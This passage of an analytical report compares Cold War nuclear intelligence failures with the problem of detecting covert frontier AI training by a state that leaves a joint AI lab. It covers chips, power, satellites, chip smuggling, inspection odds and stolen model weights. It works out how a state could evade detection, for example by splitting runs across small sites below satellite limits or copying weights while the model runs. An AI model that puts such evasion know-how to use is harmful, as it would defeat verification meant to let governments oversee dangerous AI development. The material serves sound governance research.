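Miller left out 54 assessments, about a fifth of the total, because they relied on words such as "could", "might" or "possibly" and no outcome could prove them wrong. Under the same rule, the estimate of August 1964 would count as a mistake. Rusk's statement that a Chinese test "might occur in the near future" now looks like the best forecast, but the rule would exclude it as too vague to test.

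### Iraq in 2002

A study limited to successful first tests cannot include the opposite mistake, when agencies see a weapons program that does not exist. In October 2002, most American agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program. The United States invaded in March 2003. Charles Duelfer, who later led the search for Iraqi weapons, concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its ability to make nuclear weapons after 1991.

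If the agencies' wording meant 90 percent, their Brier score was 0.81, worse than the China estimate's score on any reasonable reading. But the Brier score doesn't measure consequences. The mistaken August 1964 estimate changed very little, because Rusk prepared the public for a test anyway, while the 2002 estimate helped the government argue for a war. According to Koch, President Bush later called going to war on faulty intelligence the biggest regret of his presidency.

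The investigative journalist Gareth Porter blames a political climate in which officials assumed that Iraq had active weapons programs. The National Security Archive contrasts this with the low priority that Nixon's White House gave India. In 2002 the White House cared a great deal about Iraq, which encouraged analysts to select reports that supported its view. Closer attention from senior officials may therefore make analysts less likely to miss a real program but more likely to report one that doesn't exist.

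Governments may be wrong to accept this trade. Sokolski (2019), who ran a project on several nuclear programs, concluded that a lack of timely intelligence is rarely why governments fail to act effectively. If he is right, many missed warnings would have changed little even if governments had received them, and false alarms may do more harm than missed warnings.

Iraq also affected later judgments. *Article Review 119* (Bakich 2019) explains the political scientist Cullen Nutt's argument that an agency demands more proof after a major false alarm and accepts less after a major miss. Nutt mainly compares Israel and the United States. Israeli intelligence learned of Libya's nuclear program only when Libya gave it up in December 2003, and afterwards watched Syria intently. American agencies had been right about Libya but wrong about Iraq. They monitored a building site at Al Kibar in eastern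 Syria for years without concluding that it was a reactor, until Israel gave them photographs from inside in 2007. Even then they had only "low confidence" that Syria had a weapons program.

The reported American doubts about North Korea in 2006 fit this pattern, since they came three years after the invasion of Iraq. But Bakich offers a good counterexample. After missing the attacks of 11 September 2001, American intelligence agencies remained sceptical of links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, although the pattern predicts they would have been quick to see them. It was political appointees who claimed that the links existed.

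### Why analysts noticed Lop Nur and overlooked Pokhran

The reviewers in 1974 blamed the surprise in India largely on the low priority given to its nuclear program. The comparison with China seems to support them. A July 1966 list of intelligence objectives, published by Burr, gave the Chinese nuclear program a high priority, only somewhat below Soviet targets. The list was written after China's 1964 test, but the agencies had been photographing Chinese plants since 1959.

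The two test sites were also very different. China put its device on a tower and surrounded it with a circle of instruments that would have enclosed about 28 square kilometres, while India needed only one shaft. China had refused to sign the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, but India had signed it and so would have tested underground even if it had had nothing to hide.

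Later cases help to separate these explanations:

| Site | Type | American attention | Did analysts notice preparations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lop Nur, 1964 | Tower | High | Yes |
| Pokhran, 1974 | Shaft | Low | No, although they had photographs |
| Pokhran, 1995 | Shaft | High | Yes, but no test followed |
| Pokhran, 1998 | Shafts | High in the White House, but only one regular analyst | No |
| Punggye-ri, 2006 | Tunnel | High | Yes |

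Analysts noticed preparations at two of the four underground sites, so testing underground makes preparations harder to see but does not hide them completely. Low priority explains the missed warning in 1974 better than underground testing does, because nobody examined the photographs in time. The shaft still made the preparations harder to recognize than a tower surrounded by a large circle of instruments would have been.

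The surprise of 1998 suggests that a president's interest is not enough, and so do Miller's results. Accuracy had already improved by 1960, before President Kennedy made proliferation a higher priority, and nearly all of the improvement was in countries that the agencies had listed as intelligence targets in 1958. After allowing for other differences, Miller found that the share of correct assessments rose by about 70 percentage points for those countries and by about 14 for the rest, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. The agencies' own collection priorities seem to have mattered more than the White House's interest.

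Better satellite photography explains only part of the improvement in the estimates. The first American photographic satellites, Corona, came into use just before the estimates improved, and they covered China, India and Israel. Assessments then became more accurate for China but less accurate for Israel. Most of the improvement was in judgments about American allies in Europe and Japan, which the satellites did not cover.

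Size made some questions easier to answer and others harder. Lop Nur was easy to identify as a test site because it was so large. But Bollfrass found that assessments became less accurate as programs grew larger and more complex, and China had two routes to a bomb, several plants and much territory that nobody had photographed. India's program was simpler, and the agencies correctly judged what it could do. These effects of size help explain how the agencies could be right about China's test site and wrong about its bomb material in the same estimate. The priority they gave to China cannot explain that difference alone.

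Another possible cause is organization. In a book that Jackson introduces in *Book Review Roundtable*, the historian Vince Houghton argues that the United States produced good intelligence on Nazi Germany's nuclear program because one general, Leslie Groves, controlled the whole effort. He argues that it did badly on the Soviet program because nobody had similar control. This explanation fits India well, since reviewers after both surprises complained that nobody effectively coordinated the agencies.

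Earlier mistakes may have made the agencies cautious about predicting tests by China and India. By August 1964, their first date for a Chinese test had passed without one. By 1972, the "next few years" in which they had expected India to test had also passed without a test. In both cases, the agencies' next estimate judged an early test less likely, although China was a high intelligence priority and India a low one.

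The agencies sometimes repeated mistakes they had already identified. In January 1961, a committee reviewed why they had failed to detect Israel's nuclear program in time. It recommended much more attention to proliferation, better sharing of information between agencies, and "a concerted effort" to report on the political motives of countries that might want a bomb. Thirteen years later, reviewers examining why India's test had surprised the agencies found largely the same faults.

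## Physical signs of a hidden frontier AI program

Every nuclear bomb needs fissile material, so the analysts who watched China, India and North Korea knew which kinds of facilities to look for, even when they misread what they found. A state that trains a frontier AI model from scratch needs a large number of specialized chips and enough electricity to run them for months, and other governments can look for both.

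### What shows from outside

Training a model means adjusting the billions of numbers inside it, called weights, until its answers improve. Developers measure this work in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. They divide the work among thousands of AI chips, which need fast network links to combine their adjustments after every batch of data. The chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a data center also needs enough cooling equipment to remove it.

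The chips are indoors and the network cables are mostly out of sight, so photographs rarely show either. Power lines, substations and cooling equipment are harder to hide. Epoch AI, a research institute that catalogues large AI data centers, estimates a site's power from the cooling equipment in satellite pictures. It then estimates the site's computing capacity from regulatory filings and information about available chips. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* put one site in Nebraska at 237 megawatts for the computers alone, with as much computing capacity as 199,000 Nvidia H100s, an older chip that researchers use as a standard unit.

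### How big is a large training run?

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, review eight proposals for international AI agreements, two of which would ban training runs of more than 10²⁷ operations. Suppose a state wants to complete a run of that size in 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but in real training it might achieve 40 percent of that. The state would therefore need:

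10²⁷ / (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 290,000 chips

Nvidia's B200, on sale in 2026, does about 2.25 times as much work per second, which reduces the number to about 130,000.

The power figures come from Parshall (2026), *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*. Nvidia rates a server with eight B200s at about 14.3 kilowatts. Busy servers use about 80 percent of their rating, and Parshall adds 60 percent for cooling, which can range from 30 to 110 percent. On these assumptions, each chip accounts for 2.3 kilowatts and the whole run for about 300 megawatts.

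A state that can wait longer for training to finish needs much less hardware. It can also do the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which doubles the speed of the chips.

| Chip | Length of numbers | Time allowed | Chips needed | Power, with cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | 100 days | 290,000 | 470 megawatts |
| B200 | 16-bit | 100 days | 130,000 | 300 megawatts |
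| B200 | 16-bit | One year | 35,000 | 80 megawatts |
| H100 | 8-bit | Two years | 20,000 | 32 megawatts |
| B200 | 8-bit | Two years | 8,800 | 20 megawatts |

The 100-day runs would need one of the largest data centers in the world. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, was using 691 megawatts by early 2026 (404 Media, *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, as excerpted by beSpacific; location from TechSpot). Google's Omaha site is smaller and would take about five months to do 10²⁷ operations. The two-year runs would fit in a data center of ordinary size.

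Whether a two-year run makes sense depends on what everyone else is doing. A developer who starts a very long run may finish after a rival who waited, bought better chips and used better methods. Parshall uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run worth starting, which divides one by the combined yearly growth of hardware value, training methods and spending. At recent growth rates of 1.37, 3 and 3.5 times a year, the result is:

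1 / (ln 1.37 + ln 3 + ln 3.5) ≈ 0.375 years, or about four and a half months

Parshall thinks the limit might rise to about two years if a treaty slowed all three kinds of growth. A hidden program would therefore need to be large and fast to keep up with an open race, which would make it easier to see, but a treaty that slowed the race would also make a small, slow program worthwhile.

These figures all assume training from scratch. A state that kept copies of a joint lab's models could start from those and do less of the training itself. A state might instead try to outdo every existing developer, but no government could hide a project as large as the one considered in Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*. That project would have 27 million H100-equivalents and need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average.

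### What satellites can and cannot find

Satellites work well for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, because a data center of that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machines. Its building may cover only about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one with a row of them stands out. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the kind of air-cooled equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container.

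The direct evidence for this limit is thin. It comes from one program that searched satellite pictures for data centers. The program found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one, but there were only four of those. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think a state that worked at concealment might hide 10,000 H100s or, with difficulty, 100,000.

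Public researchers miss much larger sites because nobody has written about them. Epoch AI warned that its search might miss many data centers under 100 megawatts, according to 404 Media. The sites in its catalogue hold about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although Epoch looked only for the biggest sites and a fuller search would find more.

Analysts who find a data center must also work out what is inside. Epoch expects the computing capacity of the Omaha site to grow from 199,000 to 904,000 H100-equivalents by late 2028, while its power grows only from 237 to 395 megawatts. An analyst who correctly estimated the site's power from its cooling in 2028, but assumed that the chips were still those of 2026, would underestimate its computing capacity by a factor of almost three.

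### Why researchers prefer to count chips

In 2024, researchers published a catalogue of ten ways to check compliance with an AI agreement, including customs records, financial intelligence, inspections, and chips that report their own location. Later that year, Scher and Thiergart argued in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments should prioritize tracking chips over searching for secret data centers.

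Scher and Thiergart's main reason was that a state could divide a training run among several places. Twenty data centers with 5,000 H100s each could do the work of one with 100,000. Each would use about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, which they thought was too little to reveal the site. They expected a divided run to cost more, but even 30 percent more would be well within a government's budget.

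Scher and Thiergart added that most data centers do not do AI work, so inspectors who visited them all would waste most of their time. But AI chips come from fewer than 20 factories. They still wanted governments to watch data center construction, but considered it less reliable.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues published at Oxford in July 2025, also focuses on chips. It deliberately assumes the worst: splitting up a training run carries almost no penalty, training methods improve quickly, and armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty must cover. Even then, computing needs hardware, which inspectors can count and lock up, unlike data or algorithms. According to the report, satellites and spies could reveal only the broad shape of what another state was doing.

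In the Oxford report, Harack and colleagues judge that states can already verify an agreement to pool resources, because a shared institution normally gives its members enough information. States can't yet verify rules about what another state computes in its own data centers, though a few years of serious work might change that. A state that left a joint AI lab would therefore move its work to where others can't yet verify it.

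*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check how a state uses thousands of chips over several months. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that monitor the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. Much of this equipment still has to be built or tested against people trying to defeat it. The other three, which governments could begin using sooner, are whistleblowers, interviews and ordinary intelligence work. Satellite pictures are only a supplement. The conclusions are informed judgments about what should work, based on published research, 18 interviews with experts and the paper's own analysis.

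In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that would use chip tracking to try to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site. That limit fits the ban fairly well, since 16 H100s at 40 percent utilization would need about five years to do 10²⁴ operations. To find existing chips, the treaty would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, power monitoring, short-notice inspections and spying. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

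Most of these measures would need the suspected state's consent. Tracking new chips is a partial exception, because the factories and sellers are often in other countries. Chip tracking is therefore more useful than inspections against a state that has withdrawn from an agreement, unless that state can make good AI chips itself.

### The chips nobody can account for

Chip tracking would start with a large gap, because millions of chips are already in use. Using public information, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest could be traced too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but a million H100s could still do 10²⁷ operations in about a month.

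Some of the missing chips went to China, in violation of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's computing capacity. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch began with public allegations, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company. In another, journalists reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Many of these allegations are unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

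Epoch then had to guess how much smuggling had gone undetected. It assumed that prosecutors and journalists had found between 10 and 80 percent, with 25 percent as its central guess, partly because investigators catch about that share of tax evasion. This assumption affects the answer more than any of the court cases. As a check, Epoch made a second estimate from the number of sellers in China and the quantities they handled. The two methods gave 530,000 and 700,000, which agree reasonably well, but they share some evidence, so the second is only a partial check on the first.

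Smuggled chips are legal to resell in China, and dozens of dealers have advertised them online, so they are not necessarily part of a secret program. According to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, local authorities in Xinjiang and Qinghai had openly approved data centers for chips that Nvidia could not legally send there. Outsiders knew about the buildings but not where the chips would come from, so someone who tracked only chips or only buildings would have missed important information.

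### What are the chances of finding a covert run?

Parshall gives the most detailed numerical estimate, which concerns training spread over many small sites in the United States. Developers have made this easier with methods in which each site trains its own full copy of the model and only occasionally exchanges results with the others, so the sites need much less network capacity.

Parshall first considers which sites electricity records could rule out. Sixteen H100s and their cooling use about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households, so they would stand out in a home's records. They would usually stand out in a business's records too, because most businesses use far less power at night. That leaves about 235,000 larger sites where other uses might mask the load, and inspectors would have to visit a random sample of them.

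If *k* of *N* possible sites contain hidden chips and inspectors visit *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one is about:

1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ

For a run of 10²⁶ operations over two years, *k* is 131. Inspectors would have to visit about 5,300 sites, or roughly 2,650 a year, to have a 95 percent chance of success.

| Operations in the run | Small sites needed | Inspections a year for a 95% chance | Worst case for the inspectors |
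|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,000 | 40,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,650 | 6,700 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 270 | 800 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites, and inspectors need to find only one. For comparison, the American workplace safety agency does about 30,000 inspections a year. The main figures optimistically assume that an inspector who visits the right site always finds the chips.

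Power companies have found loads of this size before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that they did so at about 4,000 sites, each drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts. The power company compared the electricity entering local lines with the total on its customers' meters, and eventually reduced the theft by more than 80 percent.

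But the power company controlled the lines, and Parshall likewise assumes that inspectors can trust the electricity data. This is realistic for a government looking for a private group on its own territory. A state that had left a joint AI lab would control its own grid and could withhold or falsify the records. Parshall's figures show what inspectors could do with access that such a state would probably not give them.

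In the "Plan A" scenario, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the United States and China agree to monitor each other's chips. The group estimates that if China started a year before the agreement, it could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity (an 80 percent range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, according to a reader's comment quoting the estimate under *Additional research for Plan A*. Investigators could locate about 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

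This forecast is about a hypothetical agreement and assumes that the United States carries out its side competently. Even a small percentage can be a large amount of computing power. The discussion under the same post mentions a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before accounting for the chance of detection. That many chips could do 10²⁷ operations in less than three weeks. The forecasters are still fairly calm because they calculate that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

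Researchers also disagree about how much dividing a training run helps to hide it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research showing that large runs now need only about a hundredth of the network capacity they used to. It warns that within a decade outsiders might be unable to detect frontier training from its physical signs, although nobody knows whether models trained this way can keep up with the best. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist are more hopeful about detecting developers who split their work to avoid regulation. Their method relies on what cloud companies can observe, so it would not help much against a state with its own data centers.

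### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Chips resemble fissile material in that a program needs them and very few places can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is impossible at present. In this respect chips may be easier to control than plutonium, which North Korea made in a reactor it built itself.

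The nuclear comparison is weaker for judging a state's intentions. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, so making it secretly suggests a weapons program. Businesses and universities buy AI chips for ordinary reasons, and the same chips can train a frontier model or run a chatbot for customers. A large stock of chips is therefore weak evidence that a state has decided to train a frontier model, even if it shows that the state could.

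A state can also use its chips for a secret run and then return them to ordinary work, whereas exploding a bomb destroys its core. Inspectors therefore need to know how the chips have been used as well as where they are. In North Korea, inspectors could date old plutonium from a few traces in a glove box, but a chip keeps no comparable record unless its designers build one in.

The biggest difference from a nuclear program is that the computing and power a state needs for a given AI model keep falling. Estimates of the plutonium in a simple bomb range from about 3 to 8 kilograms, depending on the design. Better methods have recently cut the computing needed for a given level of AI ability by about two-thirds each year, and chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. If both trends continued, a state that wanted to match a model trained with 300 megawatts would need about 60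 megawatts a year later and 13 the year after, which is close to the limit of what satellites can reliably find. The best models would probably have improved by then, so the state would have matched only an older frontier model, though that model may still be dangerous.

The tower and instruments at Lop Nur had only one plausible purpose, but a data center looks the same whatever it computes. It does have to run for months, which gives outsiders more chances to notice it than they had with the shaft at Pokhran. Researchers cited by Parshall found that the rhythm of a data center's power use, measured at its own meter, can show whether it is training a model or answering users. Parshall reports that measurements further up the power lines can do the same. Both methods require data from inside the state's grid, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that such methods would work against a state that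 was trying to disguise its activity.

The enrichment plant at Lanzhou is a better match. Analysts could photograph it but wrongly ruled it out as the source of China's first bomb because the building looked too small. Its operators could have made up for a lack of space by taking more time, and someone training a model can make up for a lack of chips in the same way. An analyst who knew that a state had no 300-megawatt data center might conclude that it could not carry out a training run of 10²⁷ operations, even though 20 megawatts for two years might be enough. It would be safer to estimate how long the run would take on each group of chips the state could use, including chips rented abroad or divided among several sites, and to rule out only the groups that would take too long to matter.

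## People, inherited models and secrecy after a state leaves a joint AI lab

The estimates of 130,000 chips and 300 megawatts are for a state that trains its model from scratch. A state that has just left a joint AI lab may already have a trained model, and it will certainly have people who know how to build one. No group of governments had set up such a lab by early December 2026, so the evidence has to come from proposals, AI companies and the nuclear cases. The closest existing arrangement is probably EuroHPC, through which European governments buy supercomputers together, but the universities and companies that use them run their own projects.

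### What the proposals say about leaving

In 2023 Hausenloy and colleagues proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body allowed to build the most advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Other writers have taken the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory, as a model. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes another, Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites.

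*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a later note from the same research organization, Forethought, includes a draft treaty. The United States and eight allies would found the project, pay companies to develop AGI, and invite other countries, including China, to join. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes. Members would need the project's permission for any training run of their own above 10²⁷ operations. By its own account, the note is a work in progress and many of its details are probably wrong.

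The draft treaty has no clause on withdrawal. A state that left would presumably become an ordinary non-member and lose the right to buy frontier chips. If it then trained a model above the limit without permission, it would also lose its "good standing" and all AI-related trade with the members.

Forethought proposes protections against a member that tries to seize the project, and these would also hinder one that leaves. The project would encrypt the model's weights and give each founding member a part. Two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. The leaders of every founding member could also shut down the project's data centers.

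These protections have a gap when a model is running, because ordinary methods require its weights to be decrypted and reassembled wherever it runs. Half of the project's computing would take place outside the United States, on other founders' territory. A host government would have a better chance than anyone of copying the weights there, and a shutdown would not erase a copy it had already taken.

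Intelsat's history suggests that a state may not need to leave a joint project to build a rival. According to Forethought, members had free access to all of Intelsat's inventions and technical data. European governments had at first considered threatening to build a rival system, but their technology was not good enough. The agreements of 1973 included a procedure for setting up separate systems, and by the 1980s Intelsat was competing with a European one. European industry had many other ways to learn in those years, so Intelsat's data may have mattered little. Still, if a state builds a rival while remaining a member, there is no departure to alert the other members.

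Harack and colleagues treat pooling resources and transferring knowledge as separate kinds of agreement. States can verify pooling fairly easily, but they hesitate to transfer knowledge because the receiver may use it against them, and better verification technology would reduce that risk only slightly. When a member leaves a joint lab, the pooling agreement has in effect become a transfer of knowledge that the other members can no longer refuse.

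### Starting from an inherited model

When Soviet experts left China in August 1960, the Lanzhou plant was unfinished, and China took more than three years to produce weapon-grade uranium there. A copied AI model, by contrast, works immediately. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying leaves the original in place, so the lab might never notice the theft.

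Staff remember which experiments failed and how to rescue a training run that goes wrong, and much of this may not be written down. A state with the staff but no weights would have to train a model from scratch, though it could avoid many expensive mistakes. A state with the weights but few of the staff could use the model straight away but might struggle to improve it.

Suppose the state has both, and that improving the inherited model takes a tenth of the computing of a full run, or 10²⁶ operations. With Nvidia's B200 chips at 40 percent of their rated speed, a 100-day run would need:

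10²⁶ / (2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 13,000 chips

At 2.3 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that comes to about 30 megawatts. The last column of the table shows how long the same work would take at a 10-megawatt site, roughly the smallest that satellites reliably detect.

| New training needed | Chips for a 100-day run | Power, with cooling | Time at a 10-megawatt site |
|---|---|---|---|
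| All of it (10²⁷ operations) | 130,000 | 300 megawatts | 8 years |
| A tenth | 13,000 | 30 megawatts | 10 months |
| A twentieth | 6,400 | 15 megawatts | 5 months |
| A hundredth | 1,300 | 3 megawatts | 1 month |

If the work were a tenth as large, a state could finish within a year without building anything large enough to attract attention. If it already had a 300-megawatt data center for ordinary business, it could do the work there in about ten days. In either case, outsiders would not see the years of construction that gave analysts time to study Lanzhou and Lop Nur. By Parshall's figures, inspectors searching for a run spread over many small sites would also need about ten times as many visits.

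A tenth is plausible for a useful improvement, but probably too low for a state that wants to keep up with the frontier for several years. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model cost about $5.6 million in chip time, and that the further training that turned V3 into the reasoning model R1 cost about $294,000, roughly a twentieth as much. But R1 mainly improved on V3 at problems that need long reasoning, and leading developers have since spent far more on this later stage of training. A state trying to keep up would also have to train a new model from scratch at some point, which would be much easier to see.

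The draft treaty sets a limit of 10²⁷ operations but does not say whether the training that an inherited model has already received counts toward it. If it doesn't, a former member could improve the joint lab's model with an extra 10²⁶ operations, well below the limit, and still comply with the treaty.

Running a model takes chips too, which could expose a hidden program. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), thinks AI companies gain much of their advantage by running their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as outsiders can use. A state that wanted thousands of AI agents working on weapons or further AI research would need a large data center for as long as the agents worked. Outsiders might see the building but would not know its purpose.

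### Why there may be no test

A developer can finish a model without telling anyone. The leading companies already use stronger models internally than they release, so outsiders can misjudge the pace of progress.

In a recent example, a small team from METR, a California nonprofit that tests frontier models, studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. The study ran from August to October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team spent 11 weeks on it, interviewed about 15 employees, and saw staffing data, employee surveys, computing figures and the test results of unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

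Outsiders who saw only the released models could have reached a different conclusion. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks the public record could support the view that progress jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The results from unreleased models do not fit that view.

Anthropic's public account was also more reassuring than its private one. In August the company told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just under two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. After reading the private version, METR thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research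 (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

Even this access left much uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR adds that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public cannot check some of the conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying its release could help competitors.

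Mowshowitz argues that the result should have surprised nobody, since people inside the companies had been saying for some time that progress was speeding up. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5. Yet METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Outsiders had some reason to be sceptical, because an AI company benefits when investors believe its technology is advancing quickly. But if Mowshowitz is right, outsiders discounted a real warning because it came from people inside the companies.

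Access to a model is not enough to establish its limits either. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. It judged that Mythos 5 was probably a normal step forward, partly because Anthropic supplied some further information. A government that stole a copy of a former member's model would have to assess it without such information from the developer.

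A state might announce its success by releasing the model or selling a product based on it. India and North Korea both wanted the world to know about their tests, and a government that wants prestige from AI may do the same. A government that wants a military or intelligence advantage has good reason to stay quiet.

### Was DeepSeek a surprise?

DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January 2025 had some of the effect of a first nuclear test. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day as investors wondered whether good models needed so many expensive chips. President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry. Many people in Washington had assumed the cost of training and American limits on chip exports would keep Chinese companies further behind.

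But DeepSeek had hidden very little. It previewed its reasoning model in November 2024, and in December it published a technical report on V3 that gave the number of chips (2,048) and the hours of training, which come to about two months. Soon after the release, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that V3 cost roughly what the usual yearly fall in training costs would predict. Amodei had a commercial interest in calming the market and was also arguing for stricter export controls, but his argument about cost was reasonable because the widely quoted $5.6 million covered only the final training run, not earlier research or the purchase of the chips.

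Specialists who read the December report had little reason to be surprised. Most investors and politicians had not read it, much as analysts in 1974 had photographs of India's test site that nobody had examined. It is not publicly known whether any intelligence agency predicted the release.

Satellites might also miss a training run like DeepSeek's. With cooling, the 2,048 chips used for V3 would have drawn a little over 3 megawatts, about a third of the minimum that satellites can reliably detect. If DeepSeek had wanted to keep V3 secret, the training run itself would probably not have revealed it.

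### What people can reveal

In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026) argues that human informants will become more valuable as AI spreads. Mulligan, now at the research organization RAND, used to recruit and handle informants for the CIA, whose journal published the article. That background may explain some of the enthusiasm. The article mostly recommends what intelligence officers should do rather than reporting what they have achieved, but it does identify a weakness in how they work.

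Headquarters tells officers abroad what technical information to look for, and they may not recognize the value of anything else they hear. Mulligan wants every officer to have basic training in AI and a regularly updated list of subjects, including the performance of frontier models, their security, and ways of evading export controls. The reviewers of 1974 found a similar fault in India, where collectors had been asked mostly about a capability that analysts already took for granted.

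Many AI researchers have mixed feelings about their work, which might make them willing to talk. Mulligan thinks some worry more about the danger of AI than about rivalry between countries, and that intelligence officers should appeal to that concern. Foreign intelligence services can make the same appeal to people inside the joint lab. An informant who fears AI may sincerely exaggerate how advanced a program is.

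AI will make it easier to invent reports. An informant could give a model the names of colleagues, an organization chart and some past reports, and ask for a plausible new story and matching documents. Mulligan mentions a system that distinguished liars from truthful people with 98 percent accuracy in a laboratory, but expects it to do worse in the field. Even at 98 percent, if 5 informants in 100 were lying, the system would flag nearly all of them along with about 2 of the 95 honest ones, so more than a quarter of those flagged would be honest.

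The remaining members of a joint lab would have an advantage that nuclear analysts lacked, because they would have worked beside many of the departing state's experts and would know their names and what each was good at. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people in the world can contribute to frontier AI research. The remaining members could notice if twenty specialists in large training runs all took jobs at an obscure institute.

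Analysts could also watch for researchers who stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb, and he was right. A similar halt would be weaker evidence of a secret AI program, because companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons. If researchers stopped publishing in 90 percent of secret government programs and 60 percent of ordinary company projects, an analyst who started with a 20 percent suspicion should raise it only to about 27 percent after seeing a halt.

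Other signs also have innocent explanations. The table applies lessons from the nuclear cases to AI, and no one knows how reliable these signs would be.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What would make it more worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Former lab staff join one employer | Good pay | The employer has no product or customers |
| Researchers stop publishing | Commercial secrecy | A whole team stops at once |
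| Officials refuse a visit | Bad relations after the departure | They close one building and leave the rest open |
| The state buys many chips before leaving | Growing demand for AI services | Nobody will say where the chips are |
| An employee reports a secret run | A grievance, or a wish for money | The report names a site that others can check |

The third row is based on the experience of Pinajian, the American scientist. An Indian nuclear centre kept him out in 1973, although another Indian body had approved the visit. Contact with former colleagues can also mislead, as it did when Canadians accepted Indian assurances in 1972.

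### What the remaining members could prepare

Forethought's draft treaty has no plan for monitoring a former member. The recommendations below are inferences from the nuclear record, and there are good arguments against all of them.

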